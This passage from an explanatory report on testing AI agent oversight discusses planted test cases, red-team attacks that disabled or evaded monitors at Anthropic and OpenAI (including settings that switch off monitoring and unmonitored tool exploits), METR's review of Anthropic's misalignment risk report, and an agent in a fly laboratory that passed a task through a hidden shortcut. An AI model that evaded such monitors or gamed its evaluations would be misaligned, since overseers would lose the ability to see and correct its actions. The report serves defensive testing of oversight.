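The planted cases should also be rare, since people miss more of what they seldom see, but this makes the test slow. At one planted case per 100 items, 60 cases require 6,000 items, which would take a reviewer who handles 40 a day 150 working days. Five reviewers could finish in 30 days, but the firm would learn little about each of them. At one case per ten items, a single reviewer needs 15 days but will probably catch a larger share than they would if the cases were rarer. A firm that needs results quickly can still use the faster test if it treats the catch rate as a best case.

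#### Faults that nobody thought to plant

Testers can plant only faults that someone has thought of. Probably no one at Anthropic would have included a false tip on a police website among the planted faults, and a monitor that caught every planted case of stolen passwords might well have missed it.

The firm can narrow this gap by having outsiders write some of the test cases and hide them from the people who adjust the monitor, as Apollo Research did when it tested auto mode. It can also base cases on other organisations' incidents, which at least some people did not expect. Neither method measures how often the monitor would catch problems that nobody has foreseen.

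### Attacking the monitor itself

A tester can try to stop the monitor from reading bad runs, instead of planting bad runs for it to read. A METR researcher did this inside Anthropic, playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. According to METR, monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR thinks such an attack would be very hard for current models, because they would have to do much of that planning in their visible reasoning. METR made this judgement in the first half of 2026, and it is weakened by the later finding that models can do more without writing it down.

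The test at OpenAI found several ways around its monitor. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026), a Reuters story, reports one that could have left hundreds of an agent's recent actions unmonitored, and two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents. Bot Mutiny notes that changing those settings could itself have triggered an alarm. The researchers also found a simple exploit for two tools that OpenAI didn't monitor because it believed they could only read data. The researchers didn't confirm that the exploit worked.

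Planted transcripts would not have revealed these weaknesses, however many were used, because they test only how the monitor handles transcripts that reach it. OpenAI says it has patched all the weaknesses that affect its production safeguards, but METR hasn't verified this claim. OpenAI could also redact whatever it considered sensitive, so the published list may leave out the worst weaknesses.

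An ordinary firm can run a smaller version of this test in an afternoon by asking an engineer to make a payment through the agent's account without the monitor detecting it. The firm can then check which settings the engineer changed and whether the agent could have changed them too.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. One reason it gave was that its models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. Another was that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment it knows about. It called prevention only "somewhat likely" for an unknown flaw that affected a model's behaviour everywhere.

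In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

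Anthropic's report is weak evidence that this model is safe if the same methods would have produced much the same report about a more dangerous one. Anthropic lists related doubts, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and that their abilities may change suddenly as they grow. The report's conclusion may soon be out of date, because it depends on limits that each new model may not have.

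The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and ran no tests of their own. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers say Anthropic's feedback didn't change their conclusions.

### What reviewers need, seen in a fly laboratory

An agent can also pass a test despite doing the work wrongly. *The Oversight Fallacy*, by Passi and Singh, reports fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society in a computational biology laboratory. A team there tests whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex can do ordinary lab work.

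In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. It was supposed to compute an average for each fly and then average across the group, but it used one fly to stand in for all of them. That fly's speed was close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The team found the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. An invoice agent that copies account numbers from emails would pass in the same way, because most suppliers' emails are genuine. A good planted case is therefore one where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

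In another task, an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, had a quick way to check the data. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so on a plot of their positions, one line should rise as the other falls. If they don't, something is wrong with the data, and anyone who knows flies can see it at a glance. But the lines still look normal when every label is off by one video frame, which can happen when an agent passes data between the programming languages Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one.

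Passi and Singh conclude that effective oversight has four requirements, which the finance manager would meet like this:

| Requirement | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of what the system can and can't do | The manager knows that the agent may believe a fraudulent email |
| Observation of what it does | The manager can see where each account number came from |
| Control over its behaviour | The manager can restrict payments to registered accounts |
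| Timely intervention | The bank holds the batch until the manager releases it |

They found that makers of agents concentrate on intervention and neglect knowledge and observation, perhaps because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent did. A stop button is of little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. That person may still take the blame, so Passi and Singh want firms to assign oversight only to people with the time, training, expertise and authority to do it. They also want firms to have a right to an incident's records and to an independent review.

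The fieldwork shows how faults escape notice, but not how often. The laboratory team also examined agents' work as its main job, which few supervisors can do.

### Training, time and authority

Mitchell and colleagues worry that overseeing agents gradually makes people worse at it, and they propose changes to both the software and the job. A reviewer could record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that it doesn't anchor them. The software could prompt the reviewer at a risky step to name the assumption their approval depends on. Reviewers would also regularly do the underlying task without AI. The finance manager, for example, could match ten invoices by hand each month.

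The firm would also enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks, split long runs into shifts and drop targets that reward volume. It would choose reviewers who know the work and don't benefit from the approval. For example, a manager whose bonus depends on paying suppliers quickly has a reason not to phone them.

The firm could track three signs that reviewers are losing focus: shorter reviews with no change in approvals, fewer disagreements with the agent, and fewer requests for more information when the stakes rise. If a reviewer misses a planted case, the firm could give them a break or retrain them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without reviewing any better. For example, reviewers who know they are being timed can keep a review open on their screen without reading it. Planted cases should carry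 more weight than timing because they are harder to game.

If developers treat approval as a sign of success in training, careless approvals from tired reviewers may also teach agents to write confident summaries that are easy to approve without checking. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and have not measured it.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as they happen. This is a good reason to expect slower adaptation, but it doesn't rule adaptation out. Their proposals, which include breaks, rotation and unaided practice, draw on research into automation and human attention, but nobody has yet shown that these measures raise the catch rate of people who oversee agents. Most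 are cheap enough to try anyway, and a firm can test whether they help by planting cases before and after it introduces them.

### Whether to replace the reviewers

The opposing view is that firms should replace human review where an automated check does better, rather than keep trying to improve it. The best evidence for this is Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, in which its classifier blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the testers refused. A classifier also doesn't tire, and a firm can test it on thousands of cases overnight.

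That evidence covers only routine prompts, so it may not apply to a manager who can phone a supplier or a scientist who knows how a fly walks. The evidence for keeping human reviewers comes mostly from interviews, fieldwork and older experiments on automation. It helps explain why people fail and what might help them, but includes few measurements of how often well-supported reviewers catch problems.

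Firms can test whether human review adds anything to their own oversight by measuring how many of the monitor's misses people catch. In the earlier example, the monitor missed 6 of 60 planted cases. Six is too few to judge by, because reviewers who caught none of them could still have a true catch rate of up to 39% on such cases. But the firm can run the monitor on thousands of planted cases, collect 60 that it misses, and mix those into the reviewers' ordinary work. If the reviewers catch almost none, their time is better spent on other tasks, perhaps writing new test cases or confirming changes of bank details. If they catch a third, removing them would be a serious mistake wherever a single miss does great harm.

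### A checklist

These questions apply to a firm's own arrangement or to one that a supplier is offering:

1. What share of the agents' actions does a monitor finish reading, and does the list of agents come from somewhere other than the monitoring system?
2. How many planted cases did the firm use, of how many kinds, and how many did a person recognise in time?
3. Were the cases rare, and did some come late in long sessions?
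4. Has anyone outside the team tried to switch off or avoid the monitor?
5. What do the reviewers catch that the monitor misses?
6. Can a reviewer stop an action without asking permission or missing a target?
7. Has the firm repeated the tests since it last changed the model?
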